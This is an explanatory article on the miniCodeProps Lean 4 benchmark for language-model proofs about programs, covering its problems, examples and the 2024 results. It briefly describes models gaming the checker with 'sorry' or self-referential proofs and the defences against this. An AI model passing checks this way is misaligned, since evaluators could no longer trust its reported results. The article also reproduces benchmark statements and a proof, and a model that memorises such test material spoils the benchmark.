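# miniCodeProps: a Lean 4 benchmark for machine-written proofs about programs

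## Proving that a program has a property

miniCodeProps is a benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems, for language models that write proofs about computer programs. Each of its 201 problems gives the model a short program and a formal statement about what the program does. The model has to write a proof of the statement, and the proof counts only if Lean 4, a system that checks proofs mechanically, accepts it. Evan Lohn and Sean Welleck (2024), of Carnegie Mellon University, posted the first version of their paper *miniCodeProps* on 16 June 2024 and the second on 10 October. Lohn and Welleck also took it to SafeGenAi, a workshop on safe generative AI at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. The link to safety is the hope that an AI system which writes code could one day deliver a checked proof along with it, so that nobody has to take the code on trust.

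### Testing and proving

Programmers mostly check code by running it on inputs they pick and comparing the results with the answers they expect. A more systematic method is to state a general property and use a tool to generate inputs that test it. A course file from Kiel University does this for insertion sort, a simple sorting method, in the programming language Haskell. One of its properties is that the sorted list has the same length as the original, and the QuickCheck library tests this on generated lists.

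If some list breaks the property, the programmer has a counterexample and knows for certain that something is wrong. But a hundred passing lists show only that the property holds for those hundred. There are infinitely many others, and the tool may miss a bug that appears only when a list contains the same number twice.

A proof covers all inputs at once because it relies on the program's definition rather than on runs with particular inputs. But proofs about programs tend to be long and full of tedious case distinctions, where human readers lose concentration, so there is interest in having a machine check them.

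### Lean and its kernel

A proof assistant is a program that lets people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language and checks every proof automatically. Lean is a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013. The current version, Lean 4, is also a functional programming language, in which a program consists of function definitions. People can therefore run a definition as code and also prove things about it. Amazon has used Lean to verify properties of its Cedar policy language.

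Lean's textbook, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, distinguishes between using a computer to find a proof and using it to verify one that somebody else has found. Lean offers a lot of help with finding proofs, but its guarantees rest on verifying them. A small core program called the kernel does this verification. According to Lean's reference manual, the kernel does nothing except check proofs written out in full detail. Lean's more convenient tools are separate from the kernel, so if a bug in them produces a bad proof, the kernel rejects it.

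The kernel could also have bugs. One safeguard is to write a second checker and compare the results. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes such a checker, which runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original and can verify all of Mathlib, Lean's large community library of formal mathematics.

This arrangement suits language models well. A model can be as unreliable as it likes, since nobody has to read its argument and judge whether it is convincing. (The guarantee does stop at the definition: anyone who runs the compiled program also has to trust the compiler.)

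People almost always write Lean proofs using tactics, which are commands that each carry out one step, such as starting an induction or simplifying an expression. Lean assembles the fully detailed proof from them. At every point, the proof state consists of the goals, which are the statements that remain to be proved, and the assumptions available for proving them. For example, one tactic splits the goal "p and q" into the two goals "p" and "q". The proof is complete when no goals remain.

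A model can also cheat by using `sorry`, which closes any goal but produces a warning. It is a placeholder that lets people sketch a proof and fill in the gaps later, and it relies on an axiom that can prove anything, according to Lean's documentation. The statements in miniCodeProps come with `sorry` in place of a proof, and the model's task is to replace it with a real one. Benchmark designers have to forbid `sorry` explicitly. For example, *VERINA* (2025), a later Lean benchmark, lists it among forbidden "cheat codes" in its instructions to the model.

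More elaborate cheating is conceivable. The Lean manual distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from possibly malicious ones that try to mislead, and recommends extra checks where malicious attempts are a concern. *FVSpec* (2026), a benchmark of Lean problems drawn from real-world property-based tests, cites Comparator, a tool for such checks. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it, and can cross-check it with an independent kernel written in Rust.

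### Program, specification, proof

Verified code needs a program, a specification (a formal statement of what the program should do), and a proof that the program meets the specification. Lohn and Welleck illustrate this with a definition of trees, the claim that a balanced tree has an odd number of nodes, and a proof of the claim. miniCodeProps supplies the program and the specification, which it calls a property, and tests only whether a model can write the proof.

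The kernel can't check whether a statement captures what anyone wanted. Suppose someone specifies a sorting function by requiring its output to be in ascending order. A function that ignores its input and always returns the empty list meets that specification, and Lean will accept a proof of it. A high score on this benchmark would therefore mean that a model can prove the statements it is given. Lohn and Welleck accept that, even with automated proofs, a human would still have to write or validate those statements.

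### The function `ins`

One problem in the benchmark concerns a function called `ins`, which inserts a number into a list just before the first element larger than it. In Lean, `[]` is the empty list and `y :: ys` is the list that starts with `y` and continues with the list `ys`. With that notation the definition has two cases:

- `ins n []` is `[n]`.
- `ins n (y :: ys)` is `n :: y :: ys` if `n < y`, and `y :: ins n ys` otherwise.

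To insert 3 into the list [1, 5], the function uses the second case because the list isn't empty. The first element is 1. Since 3 is not less than 1, the function keeps the 1 and inserts 3 into [5]. Now 3 is less than 5, so it puts the 3 in front and stops. The result is [1, 3, 5].

The list had two elements and now has three. The property to prove is that this always happens: for every number `n` and every list `xs`,

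`length (ins n xs) = length xs + 1`

Researchers in automated proof have known this statement for a long time. A 1996 paper, *A Divergence Critic for Inductive Proof*, lists it as the lemma needed to show that insertion sort preserves length. (Insertion sort sorts the tail of the list and then inserts the first element into the result. If each insertion adds exactly one element, nothing gets lost or duplicated in the count.)

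The natural proof is by structural induction. Every list is either empty or a shorter list with one element added at the front. So it is enough to prove that the claim holds for the empty list, and that if it holds for a list `ys`, it also holds for `y :: ys`, for any `y`. The assumption that it holds for `ys` is called the induction hypothesis. For example, the claim holds for `[]`, so it holds for `[5]`, and therefore for `[1, 5]`. The same reasoning works for any other list.

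In 2024, Lohn and Welleck tried OpenAI's GPT-4, which produced a seven-line proof that Lean accepts. The proof opens with `induction xs with`, which splits the goal into two, one for the empty list and one for the longer list.

The line `| nil => simp [ins]` deals with the empty list. The tactic `simp` simplifies the goal by rewriting, and the `[ins]` tells it to use the definition of `ins` as it does so. The goal is

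`length (ins n []) = length [] + 1`

and by definition `ins n []` is `[n]`, which has length 1. The right-hand side is 0 + 1. Both sides agree and the goal disappears.

Next comes `| cons y ys ih =>`, which opens the other case and gives names to the things in it: `y` for the first element, `ys` for the rest of the list, and `ih` for the induction hypothesis, `length (ins n ys) = length ys + 1`. What remains to be proved is the same equation with `y :: ys` in place of `ys`. Another `simp [ins]` unfolds the definition, and since `y :: ys` is one longer than `ys`, the goal is now in effect

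`length (if n < y then n :: y :: ys else y :: ins n ys) = length ys + 2`

Simplification alone cannot go further, because `n < y` could be true or false. The tactic `split_ifs with h` splits the goal into two, one with the extra assumption that `n < y` is true and the other with the assumption that it is false. It names the assumption `h` in each.

In the branch where `n < y`, the list is `n :: y :: ys`. This is `ys` with two elements in front, so its length is `length ys + 2`, and `{ simp }` proves this case without the induction hypothesis.

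In the other branch the list is `y :: ins n ys`, whose length is one more than the length of `ins n ys`. We need the induction hypothesis to show that `ins n ys` has length `length ys + 1`, because the definitions alone don't show it. Adding one for the `y` gives `length ys + 2`. The last line, `{ simp [ih] }`, completes the proof by simplifying with the induction hypothesis.

The proof follows the function closely. `ins` calls itself only when `n` is not less than `y`, and the proof needs the induction hypothesis only in that case. Johansson, Dixon and Bundy (2010), in *Case-Analysis for Rippling and Inductive Proof*, automated this pattern without a language model. Their program, IsaPlanner, splits an "if" as soon as one appears, passes the easy branch to a simplifier and guides the other towards the induction hypothesis. They tested it on 87 theorems about lists, numbers and trees that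 it could not previously prove, and it proved 47, each in under a second. A specialised program could therefore produce a proof like the one for `ins` well before 2024. GPT-4's contribution was to do so as a general-purpose model that had to write the Lean text itself.

Writing the proof text correctly is part of the difficulty. The first version of the paper also includes a failed attempt by GPT-4 to prove the same property. The attempt used the right approach, induction followed by a split on the comparison, but it had `byCases` where Lean 4 has `by_cases`, followed by case markers that don't belong there. The proof works once those two errors are corrected by hand. The benchmark gives no partial credit, so a nearly correct attempt like this scores the same as a nonsensical one.

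Lohn and Welleck chose `ins` because Mathlib doesn't contain it, so the model has to reason about code it hasn't seen there. I'm less sure that the model hasn't seen it elsewhere.

The function is the standard helper in insertion sort, and the Kiel course file defines it in Haskell under the same name. A large training set of public code very likely contains something close to it.

The property is also weak, because a function that always put the new number at the front of the list would satisfy it too. A stronger claim is that inserting into an ordered list gives an ordered list, and its proof has to carry an assumption about the input through the induction. According to Johansson and colleagues, IsaPlanner needed this lemma to prove that insertion sort sorts, but could not find it.

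Sometimes the obvious induction fails even though the statement is true. *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) gives a small example in Lean. One function computes the length of a list by plain recursion, and another walks along the list with a running count. To prove that they agree, the obvious induction hypothesis is that the count is correct for the tail when it starts from 0. But the count is already 1 when the function reaches the tail, so the hypothesis doesn't apply. The solution is to first prove the more general statement that, for every starting value `n`, the result is `n` more than the result from 0. That hypothesis also covers a start from 1, so the induction succeeds.

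Finding the more general statement takes some insight, and no algorithm can settle every statement that calls for induction, so even short programs can make hard test problems.

### Why small problems

Many machine-checked proofs about programs were already available for testing models in 2024, but most came from big projects. CoqGym, a benchmark for the proof assistant Coq, draws on more than 100 code repositories. Other researchers took their problems from CompCert, a C compiler verified in Coq, or from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a collection for the proof assistant Isabelle. Proofs in such projects depend on definitions and lemmas from elsewhere in the project, so when a model fails on one, it is hard to know whether it couldn't do the reasoning or couldn't keep track of the dependencies.

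Lean had small, self-contained problems, but they were about mathematics. The best known set is miniF2F, with 488 theorems from mathematics competitions. Its simplicity and influence inspired miniCodeProps and its name. Provers for such problems typically train on Mathlib, where they learn to use its theorems and to apply tactics for things like nonlinear arithmetic. It was unclear how much this would help them prove properties of newly defined recursive functions, and Lohn and Welleck knew of no machine-learning work on verifying programs in Lean.

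So Lohn and Welleck set out to find a minimal set of meaningful program properties that the provers of the day could not handle. They compare this set to a job interview for software engineers. An expert engineer works in a large, complicated codebase, but an employer still expects them to solve a short self-contained exercise, and would worry if they couldn't. Lohn and Welleck call their properties a "minimum level of competency" for automated provers, but acknowledge that success on them is only a proxy for success on realistic code.

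The comparison fits problems like `ins` well but is less apt for the harder parts of the benchmark, because some lemmas there took people hours to prove.

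## How the benchmark was built and what it contains

Lohn and Welleck translated most of the problems in miniCodeProps from Tons of Inductive Problems (TIP), a collection for testing automated provers. The only new statements are 28 lemmas needed for Lean to accept some of the translated programs.

### Tons of Inductive Problems

*TIP* (Claessen, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) presented the collection as a standard test set, so that developers of induction provers could compare their provers on the same problems. The collection then had 340 problems from three sources.

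Of these, 85 come from the 2010 evaluation of IsaPlanner, the specialised prover that splits an "if" as soon as one appears. One example is

`drop n (map f xs) = map f (drop n xs)`

Here `map f` applies the function `f` to every element of a list and `drop n` removes the first `n` elements. The statement is that the order of the two operations doesn't matter. Claessen and colleagues call these 85 problems relatively easy. Most can be proved with structural induction and the function definitions, and only 15 need an extra lemma that the prover has to discover.

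Another 50 come from a 1996 study of how provers can discover such lemmas, and are generally a bit harder. The study didn't define its functions, so Claessen and colleagues used the definitions from their own prover, HipSpec. They added 205 new problems on subjects such as binary search trees, regular expressions, heaps and sorting. As far as they knew, nobody had yet fully automated all the proofs about sorting and heaps, and they offered these as challenges.

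By 2012, Zeno could prove 82 of the 85 IsaPlanner problems and ACL2s could prove 74, compared with 47 for IsaPlanner itself, according to figures quoted in *Automating Induction for Solving Horn Clauses* (2016). Every prover that proved more than 70 could discover lemmas on its own. The newer problems remained difficult for longer. The prover in *Template-Based Conjecturing for Automated Induction in Isabelle/HOL* (2022), which generates candidate lemmas from templates, still struggled with the harder ones.

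### From Haskell to Lean

Lohn and Welleck took the problems from TIP's Haskell files, which gave them some assurance that people in code verification cared about them. They wanted problems about programs, so they left out files that were mainly about mathematical induction and translated three of the others into Lean 4 by hand. They kept the set small because testing a prover can take many calls to a language model for each statement.

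The paper doesn't name the three files. But the original easy statements are named `prop_1` to `prop_86` and are about lists, numbers and trees, so they very probably come from the IsaPlanner set. If so, specialised provers could prove nearly all of them by 2012.

Unlike Haskell, Lean requires a proof that a recursive function always stops. When translating the programs, Lohn and Welleck found that Lean couldn't prove this automatically for some of the sorting functions, so they wrote and proved the necessary lemmas. They then removed the proofs and added the lemmas to the benchmark as further problems.

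The current version has 201 statements in three parts:

| Part | Difficulty | Numbers | Lists | Trees | Heaps | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medley | easy | 21 | 84 | 5 | 0 | 110 |
| Termination | medium | 3 | 22 | 0 | 3 | 28 |
| Sorting | hard | 0 | 63 | 0 | 0 | 63 |

Lohn and Welleck proved the 28 termination lemmas, so those are known to be provable. They don't report proving the sorting statements. If a translation error made one of those false, no model could prove it.

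### Medley: the last element of a joined list

Medley is a mix of simple facts about list, number and tree functions, including the one about `ins`. A typical proof needs a standard induction and one or two library theorems.

The statement `prop_60` is about `last`, which returns the last element of a list of numbers. The function has to return some number for every list, so `last []` is 0. The statement is

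`not (null ys) → last (xs ++ ys) = last ys`

where `xs ++ ys` is the two lists joined together and `null ys` is true if `ys` is empty. In words, if `ys` isn't empty, the last element of the joined list is the last element of `ys`. For example, joining [1, 2] and [7, 9] gives [1, 2, 7, 9], and both sides are 9. The condition is necessary. If `xs` is [4] and `ys` is empty, the left side is 4 and the right side is 0.

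The natural proof is by induction on `xs`. If `xs` is empty, the two sides are identical. Otherwise, the proof has to drop the first element of `xs` without changing the last element of the combined list. The definition of `last` allows this only when another element follows the first, because it treats a one-element list separately. Another element always follows here because `ys` isn't empty, but the prover has to establish that before it can use the induction hypothesis.

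Another Medley statement, `prop_84`, is about a function that pairs up the elements of two lists. Pairing [1, 2, 3] with [7, 8, 9] gives (1, 7), (2, 8) and (3, 9). If the second list is made by joining [7] and [8, 9], then cutting the first list into [1] and [2, 3], pairing the pieces separately and joining the results gives the same pairs. A proof can use induction on the first piece of the second list, but each step also removes an element from the first list. The induction hypothesis therefore has to cover all possible first lists, and a prover that fixes the first list at the start gets stuck.

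### Termination: taking a heap apart

Lean requires functions to terminate because a function defined by `f n = f n + 1` would let anyone subtract `f n` from both sides and prove that 0 equals 1. For a function like `ins`, Lean finds the termination proof automatically, because each recursive call works on the tail of the previous list. Sorting functions often rearrange their input in more complicated ways, and then the programmer has to supply the proof.

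The example in *More Inequalities*, a chapter of *Functional Programming in Lean*, is merge sort, which splits a list in two, sorts both halves and merges the results. Lean rejects the definition until someone proves that the halves are shorter than the original list. But they aren't always shorter, since splitting the one-element list ["basalt"] gives ["basalt"] and []. The solution is to prove first that the halves are never longer than the original list, and then that they are shorter if the list has at least two elements.

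The 28 lemmas in miniCodeProps support termination proofs for four unusual sorting algorithms. One of the lemmas is about heapsort, which first puts the numbers into a heap, a tree with the smallest number at the top. A function called `toList` then turns the heap into an ordered list. If `x` is the number at the top and `p` and `q` are the two branches below it, the rule is

`toList (node p x q) = x :: toList (hmerge p q)`

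So the function outputs the top number, merges the two branches into a new heap and calls itself on that.

A heap of 6 numbers might have 1 at the top, one branch containing 2, 5 and 8, and another containing 3 and 4. The function outputs 1 and merges the two branches into a heap of 5. It then outputs 2 and continues with a heap of 4. The heap shrinks by one number each time, so the function must stop.

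Lean can't see this by itself because the merged heap isn't a part of the old one. It is a new heap that `hmerge` has built, and if `hmerge` duplicated a number along the way, the count might never fall. The missing lemma is

`numElem (hmerge p q) < numElem (node p x q)`

where `numElem` counts the numbers in a heap. In the example it says that 5 is less than 6.

Lohn and Welleck prove this in four lines. The proof uses the lemma `merge_elems` to replace the size of the merged heap with the sum of the sizes of the branches, here 3 + 2. The size of the original heap is 1 + 3 + 2 by definition, and an arithmetic tactic finishes the proof. Most of the difficulty is in proving `merge_elems`, which requires showing that merging neither loses nor duplicates anything.

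Lohn and Welleck consider the termination lemmas useful test problems because proving such lemmas is tedious work that people who write verified programs have to do all the time. One weakness is that their paper prints the full proof of the heap lemma, so a model trained since June 2024 may have seen the answer.

### Sorting: what it takes to specify a sort

The hardest part consists of 63 statements about sorting functions. For heapsort, `hsort`, Lohn and Welleck show four:

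- `hsort xs` is in ascending order.
- Every number occurs as often in `hsort xs` as in `xs`.
- `hsort xs` is a permutation of `xs`, meaning that it has the same elements, possibly in a different order.
- `hsort xs` equals `isort xs`, the result of insertion sort.

The first statement alone is too weak, because a function that always returns the empty list satisfies it. The permutation statement rules that function out, since the empty list is not a permutation of [3, 1]. But the permutation statement alone is also too weak, because a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies it. Together, the two statements are enough to define a correct sorting algorithm, and *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter that uses the proof assistant Coq, requires exactly these two properties in its definition.

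Real bugs can be less obvious than an empty list. A faulty Haskell function in *test-sort.hs* (Matela, 2017) takes the first element of a list and puts the sorted smaller elements before it and the sorted larger ones after it. It drops any other elements equal to the first, so [2, 1, 2] becomes [1, 2]. The output is in order, but 2 occurs once instead of twice, which violates the second statement.

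Lohn and Welleck summarize the second statement as preserving "the list size", but it is stronger. A function that replaced every element with 0 would turn [3, 1] into [0, 0], which has the right size and is in order. The function would fail the second statement because 3 is no longer in the list.

The four statements overlap a lot. Two lists are permutations of each other exactly when every number occurs equally often in both, so the second and third statements are equivalent. The fourth follows from the first and third if insertion sort is correct, because a list of numbers has only one ascending arrangement. A person would probably prove two of them and derive the others. In the benchmark each one is a separate problem, so the 63 statements contain far fewer than 63 independent challenges.

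Equivalent statements can differ in how hard they are to prove. *Insertion Sort* gives three definitions of an ordered list and recommends the one that doesn't mention list positions, because it is the easiest to work with.

Neither version of the paper explains the count of 63. Lohn and Welleck write that they implemented nine sorting algorithms and repeated the properties for each, which at four statements per algorithm would make 36. No number of algorithms with four statements each gives 63, because 63 isn't a multiple of 4. Lohn and Welleck also mention two versions of heapsort, so perhaps they count variants as one algorithm. Sixteen functions would give 64 statements, or 63 without the pointless one that insertion sort agrees with itself, but this is only a guess that fits the arithmetic.

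### What the model gets to see

The benchmark is a text file with one line per problem. For `prop_60`, the line contains the name, the statement with `sorry` in place of the proof, and the statement's location in the source code. It also contains the initial proof state, in which `xs` and `ys` are lists of numbers and the goal is the statement itself.

The `deps` field holds the definitions and lemmas needed to make sense of the statement. Here they are `last` and `null`, together with the command that loads Mathlib. Another field gives the last line needed from each source file, so a tester can reconstruct everything before the statement.

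Each problem also has a score from 1 to 5 as a rough guide to difficulty. `prop_60` has a score of 5, although it belongs to the easy part. Lohn and Welleck don't explain in the paper how they assigned the scores.

In the first version of the paper, Lohn and Welleck proposed four ways to use this data. The most minimal is to give the model only the proof state. This approach made sense for earlier mathematics provers because most of the definitions had appeared in their training data. In `prop_60`, however, the name `last` suggests what the function does, but the proof state doesn't show that `last []` is 0. Lohn and Welleck expected the proof state alone to be insufficient for many of the proofs.

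The second mode adds the dependencies, and the third adds everything that comes before the statement in the source files. A model in the third mode has more to read and must work out what is relevant, but it may also find helpful lemmas. In the heap example, the statement mentions only heaps, merging and counting, so the dependencies need not include `merge_elems`. A model without that lemma would have to come up with and prove it before the short proof could work. Lohn and Welleck consider the third mode the closest to what a human expert does.

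In the fourth mode, the model gets Lean's error messages and can try again, up to a fixed number of attempts. Lohn and Welleck thought this would make the comparison with people fairer, since even experts may need several rounds of feedback for a simple proof. Scores from different modes aren't directly comparable, because a model may fail in one mode when it lacks information that another mode provides.

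### From 177 to 201 statements

The first version of the benchmark had 177 statements, with 86 in Medley, 28 in Termination and 63 in Sorting. The second version has 24 more, which were added in a single update to Lohn and Welleck's public dataset, labeled "extra 24 properties from TIP". The composition table in the second version of the paper lists them all under Medley, which grows to 110 statements. Twenty of the new statements are about lists and four are about trees, and they come with 19 additional functions.

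Other parts of the paper don't match this table. Lohn and Welleck still tell users to sort the problems by name: `prop_1` to `prop_86` are Medley, any other name that starts with "prop" is Sorting, and the rest are Termination. This rule puts the 24 new statements in Sorting or Termination, depending on their names, which the paper doesn't list. The results table likewise has 86 statements under Medley and 115 under the two harder parts, which should have only 91. The 24 additions therefore seem to have been counted among the medium and hard problems, which affects the scores for both groups.

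## The 2024 experiments on the benchmark

Lohn and Welleck tested language models on miniCodeProps for the June 2024 version of their paper and again for the October version. The best score rose from 48 of 177 statements to 75 of 201. Most of the successes were in Medley, the easy part of the benchmark. In June, the models proved none of the statements about sorting, and the October version gives no separate figure for sorting.

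### Whole proofs and single tactics

A tester can use a language model as a prover by giving it the definitions and the statement and asking for a complete proof, which Lean then accepts or rejects. Because the model's output is partly random, the tester can ask for several proofs and count the statement as proved if Lean accepts at least one. The score pass@k is the share of statements proved with k attempts at each.

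The number of attempts strongly affects a model's chance of proving a statement. If a model has a 5 percent chance on each independent try, it has a 34 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 8 tries and an 81 percent chance in 32.

The other way is to build the proof one tactic at a time. The model reads the current proof state and suggests several tactics. Lean tries them all, and each one that works leads to a new proof state, for which the model can suggest more tactics. The possible proofs soon form a tree too big to explore in full, so the tester needs a rule for choosing which proof state to try next.

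Best-first search always continues from the most promising state it has found so far. A common measure of promise is how probable the model considered the tactics that led there. Say the model gives tactic A a probability of 0.6 and tactic B 0.25. The search looks at what follows A first. If the best tactic there has a probability of 0.3, that path now stands at 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the search turns to B. (Programs usually add logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the same ranking.)

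A search also needs limits. *LLMSTEP* (Welleck and Saha, 2023) describes a tool that suggests next tactics to people writing Lean proofs. When Welleck and Saha tested its model as a prover, they allowed 32 suggestions per proof state and 10 minutes per theorem.

A model that writes a whole proof at once has to predict the goals that remain after each tactic, whereas in a search Lean computes them and gives them to the model. However, whole-proof generation is compatible with chain-of-thought reasoning (CMU course slides, 2025), so the model can first plan the proof in ordinary text.

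### June 2024

The first round tested three models that suggested tactics and one that wrote whole proofs. Pythia-2.8B, the default model in LLMSTEP, has 2.8 billion parameters and was trained further on proof steps from Mathlib. Llemma-7B is a larger model specialised in mathematics. The smallest, ntp-context-1.3B, was trained to suggest tactics from the proof state and the surrounding file. GPT-4-turbo, which wrote whole proofs, had 8 attempts per statement and a prompt with some worked examples from outside the benchmark.

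| Prover, June 2024 | Medley | Termination | Sorting | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-2.8B | 44/86 | 1/28 | 0/63 | 45/177 |
| Llemma-7B | 46/86 | 2/28 | 0/63 | 48/177 |
| ntp-context-1.3B | 38/86 | 0/28 | 0/63 | 38/177 |
| GPT-4-turbo, pass@8 | 44/86 | 1/28 | 0/63 | 45/177 |

Pythia's score is surprising because the model received only the proof state, the format of its training data, while the other models also received the definitions.

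Pythia could still use Lean to unfold a definition, though. The tactic `simp [last]` works whether or not the model has seen the code for `last`, and the next proof state shows the result. Hu, Zhu and Welleck (2024) found that a similar model relied on `simp` for unfamiliar definitions in *miniCTX*, a benchmark of theorems that depend on other material in their Lean projects. On theorems that needed only new definitions, it did about as well as a model that could read the file. When they switched off `simp` and similar tools for a model working on textbook exercises, its score fell from 41 to 27 percent.

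Lohn and Welleck concluded from the June results that methods for proving mathematics "transfer imperfectly" to proofs about programs. They cited the number of failures in Medley, where the statements are fairly simple.

The evidence that some proving ability was lost in moving from mathematics to programs is weaker than it looks. In Welleck and Saha's own tests, Pythia proved 48 percent of a set of Mathlib theorems it hadn't trained on and 28 percent of the competition problems in miniF2F, compared with 51 percent of Medley. So it did no worse on simple programs than on the kind of mathematics it had trained on. These scores show a loss only if Medley should have been much easier for Pythia than Mathlib. That may be true, but Lohn and Welleck didn't test the models on mathematical statements of matched difficulty. They also say that the models did better on properties closer to mathematics,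 but they don't give separate scores.

### October 2024

For the second round, Lohn and Welleck replaced GPT-4-turbo with GPT-4o and gave it 32 attempts per statement instead of 8. This time they used only one tactic model, ntp-ctx-1.3B, because it was the only one at the time trained specifically to read both a proof state and additional context.

Lohn and Welleck also tried a refinement method for statements that GPT-4o had failed to prove. They put all 32 failed proofs of a statement into a single prompt and asked the model to learn from them and write a new proof. GPT-4o got 16 attempts at this. If those failed too, another prompt used the 16 new failed proofs instead of the first 32, and the model got a final 16 attempts, for a total of 64. Lohn and Welleck mention only the failed proofs as input, not Lean's error messages, so the model apparently had to identify the mistakes on its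 own.

| Prover, October 2024 | Medley | Termination and Sorting | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, pass@32 | 65/86 | 5/115 | 70/201 |
| GPT-4o with refinement | 67/86 | 8/115 | 75/201 |
| ntp-ctx-1.3B | 62/86 | 10/115 | 72/201 |

Refinement proved five more statements, and Lohn and Welleck take the three outside Medley as a sign that better algorithms could bring further gains. But refinement starts only after the first 32 attempts have failed, so it can't lower the score. It also doubles the number of attempts, and 32 more ordinary attempts might have proved some of the five. Lohn and Welleck say that refinement beat 64 ordinary attempts in a small experiment, but they give no figures.

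They were also encouraged that a small model trained on Mathlib did about as well as GPT-4o, and they suggest training models specifically for proofs about programs. The obstacle is a shortage of such proofs to train on. For comparison, Hu and colleagues extracted 307,049 proof steps from Mathlib for their model.

The near tie is between two whole systems, and the small model had much more help from Lean. Lohn and Welleck used the search settings from miniCTX. They don't list them, but the defaults in cmu-l3's *minictx-eval*, the code for running that benchmark, are 100 iterations with 32 samples each. That allows up to 3,200 suggested tactics per statement. GPT-4o got 32 complete proofs, or 64 with refinement, and never saw a proof state along the way. (Then again, a single tactic from a small model is far cheaper to generate than a whole proof from GPT-4o.)

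Hu and colleagues' results give cleaner evidence for specialised training. They trained two versions of the same 1.3-billion-parameter model on Mathlib, one with only proof states as input and one that also read the file up to that point. Using best-first search, the first version proved 20 percent of the miniCTX test problems and the second proved 36 percent. Since the base model and the type of search were the same, most of that difference probably comes from the file text. This supports training models to read the code around a statement, although the miniCTX problems come mostly from mathematics.

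### The problem with the 115

The 115 statements in the October column for Termination and Sorting are probably the 91 that belong there plus the 24 easy additions, though the paper doesn't explain the number.

If it is right, the percentages for both groups are wrong. For example, ntp-ctx-1.3B proved 10 of the 115. If all ten were among the additions, the model proved none of the 91 harder statements and 72 of the 110 easy ones. If none were, it proved 10 of the 91 and 62 of the 110.

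| Prover, October 2024 | Medley, as published | Medley with all 110 statements | The 91 harder statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, pass@32 | 76% | 59–64% | 0–5% |
| GPT-4o with refinement | 78% | 61–68% | 0–9% |
| ntp-ctx-1.3B | 72% | 56–65% | 0–11% |

The 24 additions can't have been easy for these models. At its rate on the original 86 statements, GPT-4o would have proved about 18 of them, but it proved at most 5, counting every success outside Medley as an addition. The small model proved at most 10. The additions may be harder than their label suggests, or something in the test set-up may have lowered the models' scores on them.

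Either way, the provers failed on nearly all the medium and hard statements, which is Lohn and Welleck's main conclusion. But it is impossible to tell whether any model in October proved a statement about sorting. The totals out of 201 are the safest figures to quote because they don't depend on how the statements are grouped.

### Why the Medley scores rose

OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo proved 44 of the original 86 Medley statements in the first round, and GPT-4o proved 65 in the second. GPT-4o was a newer model, but it also had four times as many attempts. The prompts may have differed as well, since Lohn and Welleck mention worked examples only for June. The results don't show how much each of these differences contributed to the increase.

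The 1.3-billion-parameter model's score rose even more, from 38 to 62, and the model may have been the same both times. In June, Lohn and Welleck called it ntp-context-1.3B and credited a tutorial by Welleck. In October, they called it ntp-ctx-1.3B and credited the miniCTX paper. But the model list in *ntptutorial II* and the defaults in cmu-l3's code both give the full name `ntp-mathlib-context-deepseek-coder-1.3b`. The developers could have updated the model under the same name, but the simplest reading is that Lohn and Welleck ran one model in two ways.

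In that case, the change in how they ran the model accounts for the 24 additional statements proved. The input layout may be one reason. The model's developers say on its Hugging Face page that the file text and the proof state should go in separate, marked parts of the input. In October, Lohn and Welleck used the miniCTX layout and also included the tactics chosen so far. In June, they used a modified version of LLMSTEP, and they don't state the layout or the size of the search. A bigger search budget could also explain much of the gain.

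The small model came last in June but nearly tied with GPT-4o in October. A change in set-up may have raised its score by more than OpenAI's models gained from a new version and extra attempts combined. The June ranking is therefore weak evidence of which model was better at proofs.

The checking also changed before the 24 additions. An update in the benchmark's Hugging Face history is labeled "removed recursive proving to reduce false positives". This probably refers to proofs that use the statement they are supposed to prove. Lean rejects such a proof when it checks the finished theorem, but a search that looks only for a state with no goals left can count it as a success. The label doesn't show whether the update affected any published score.

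### A variable fixed too early

The scores don't show how close the failed proofs came to being correct. Lohn and Welleck printed two GPT-4 attempts at `prop_84`, the Medley statement about pairing up lists. One was wrong and the other right, but both had the same basic plan.

Here `xs` is the first list, and `ys` and `zs` joined together are the second. Both proofs use induction on `ys`. If `xs` is [1, 2, 3], `ys` is [7, 8] and `zs` is [9], the first pair is (1, 7) on both sides of the equation. Removing that pair leaves the same claim to prove for [2, 3], [8] and [9].

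The failed proof begins with `induction ys with`. This keeps `xs` fixed, so the induction hypothesis is about [1, 2, 3], [8] and [9]. It has the right second list but the wrong first one, so it can't prove the claim about [2, 3].

The successful proof begins with `induction ys generalizing xs with`, so the hypothesis covers every first list, including [2, 3]. The proof then splits on whether `xs` is empty, simplifies, and applies the hypothesis in the last line. It gives the simplifier several definitions it doesn't need, which does no harm.

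The failed proof also uses the keyword `match` where Lohn and Welleck say it should have `cases`. This is a mistake in writing Lean, like the one in GPT-4's failed proof about `ins`, whereas the missing `generalizing xs` is a mistake in the argument itself.

Lean accepts this mistake when it is made, because induction with `xs` fixed is a legal step. The proof fails only at the end, when the hypothesis doesn't fit. A tactic-by-tactic search can then go back and try a different first step, provided it has budget left and the model generates the more general induction. A model writing a whole proof has to choose that induction in the first line, before the problem appears.

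### Heapsort with the gaps left in

GPT-4's attempt to prove that heapsort puts a list in order was much further from working. It cites two lemmas about heaps but never uses the results, and in place of the specific heaps it has three dots and a comment calling them placeholders. It also tries to generalise over `MyHeap`, which is the type of all heaps, not a variable in the proof. Lohn and Welleck say that correcting the proof would be non-trivial.

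Filling in the placeholders wouldn't have been enough to show that heapsort's output is in order. The two lemmas, `merge_elems` and the termination lemma that depends on it, are both about the size of heaps, and they only help to show that heapsort terminates.

A natural proof would start from the rule that the number at the top of a heap is no larger than any number below it. It would show that a heap built from a list follows this rule, and that merging two heaps preserves it. Then each number that heapsort outputs is no larger than those still in the heap, so the output is in order. GPT-4 instead tried induction on the input list, but adding one number to the list can rearrange the whole heap, so the result for the shorter list is of little direct use.

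To find the natural proof, a model must first come up with the right facts about heaps and prove them. Lohn and Welleck gave the models only the definitions and lemmas needed to understand each statement, so the models could not see any other helpful lemmas in the source files.

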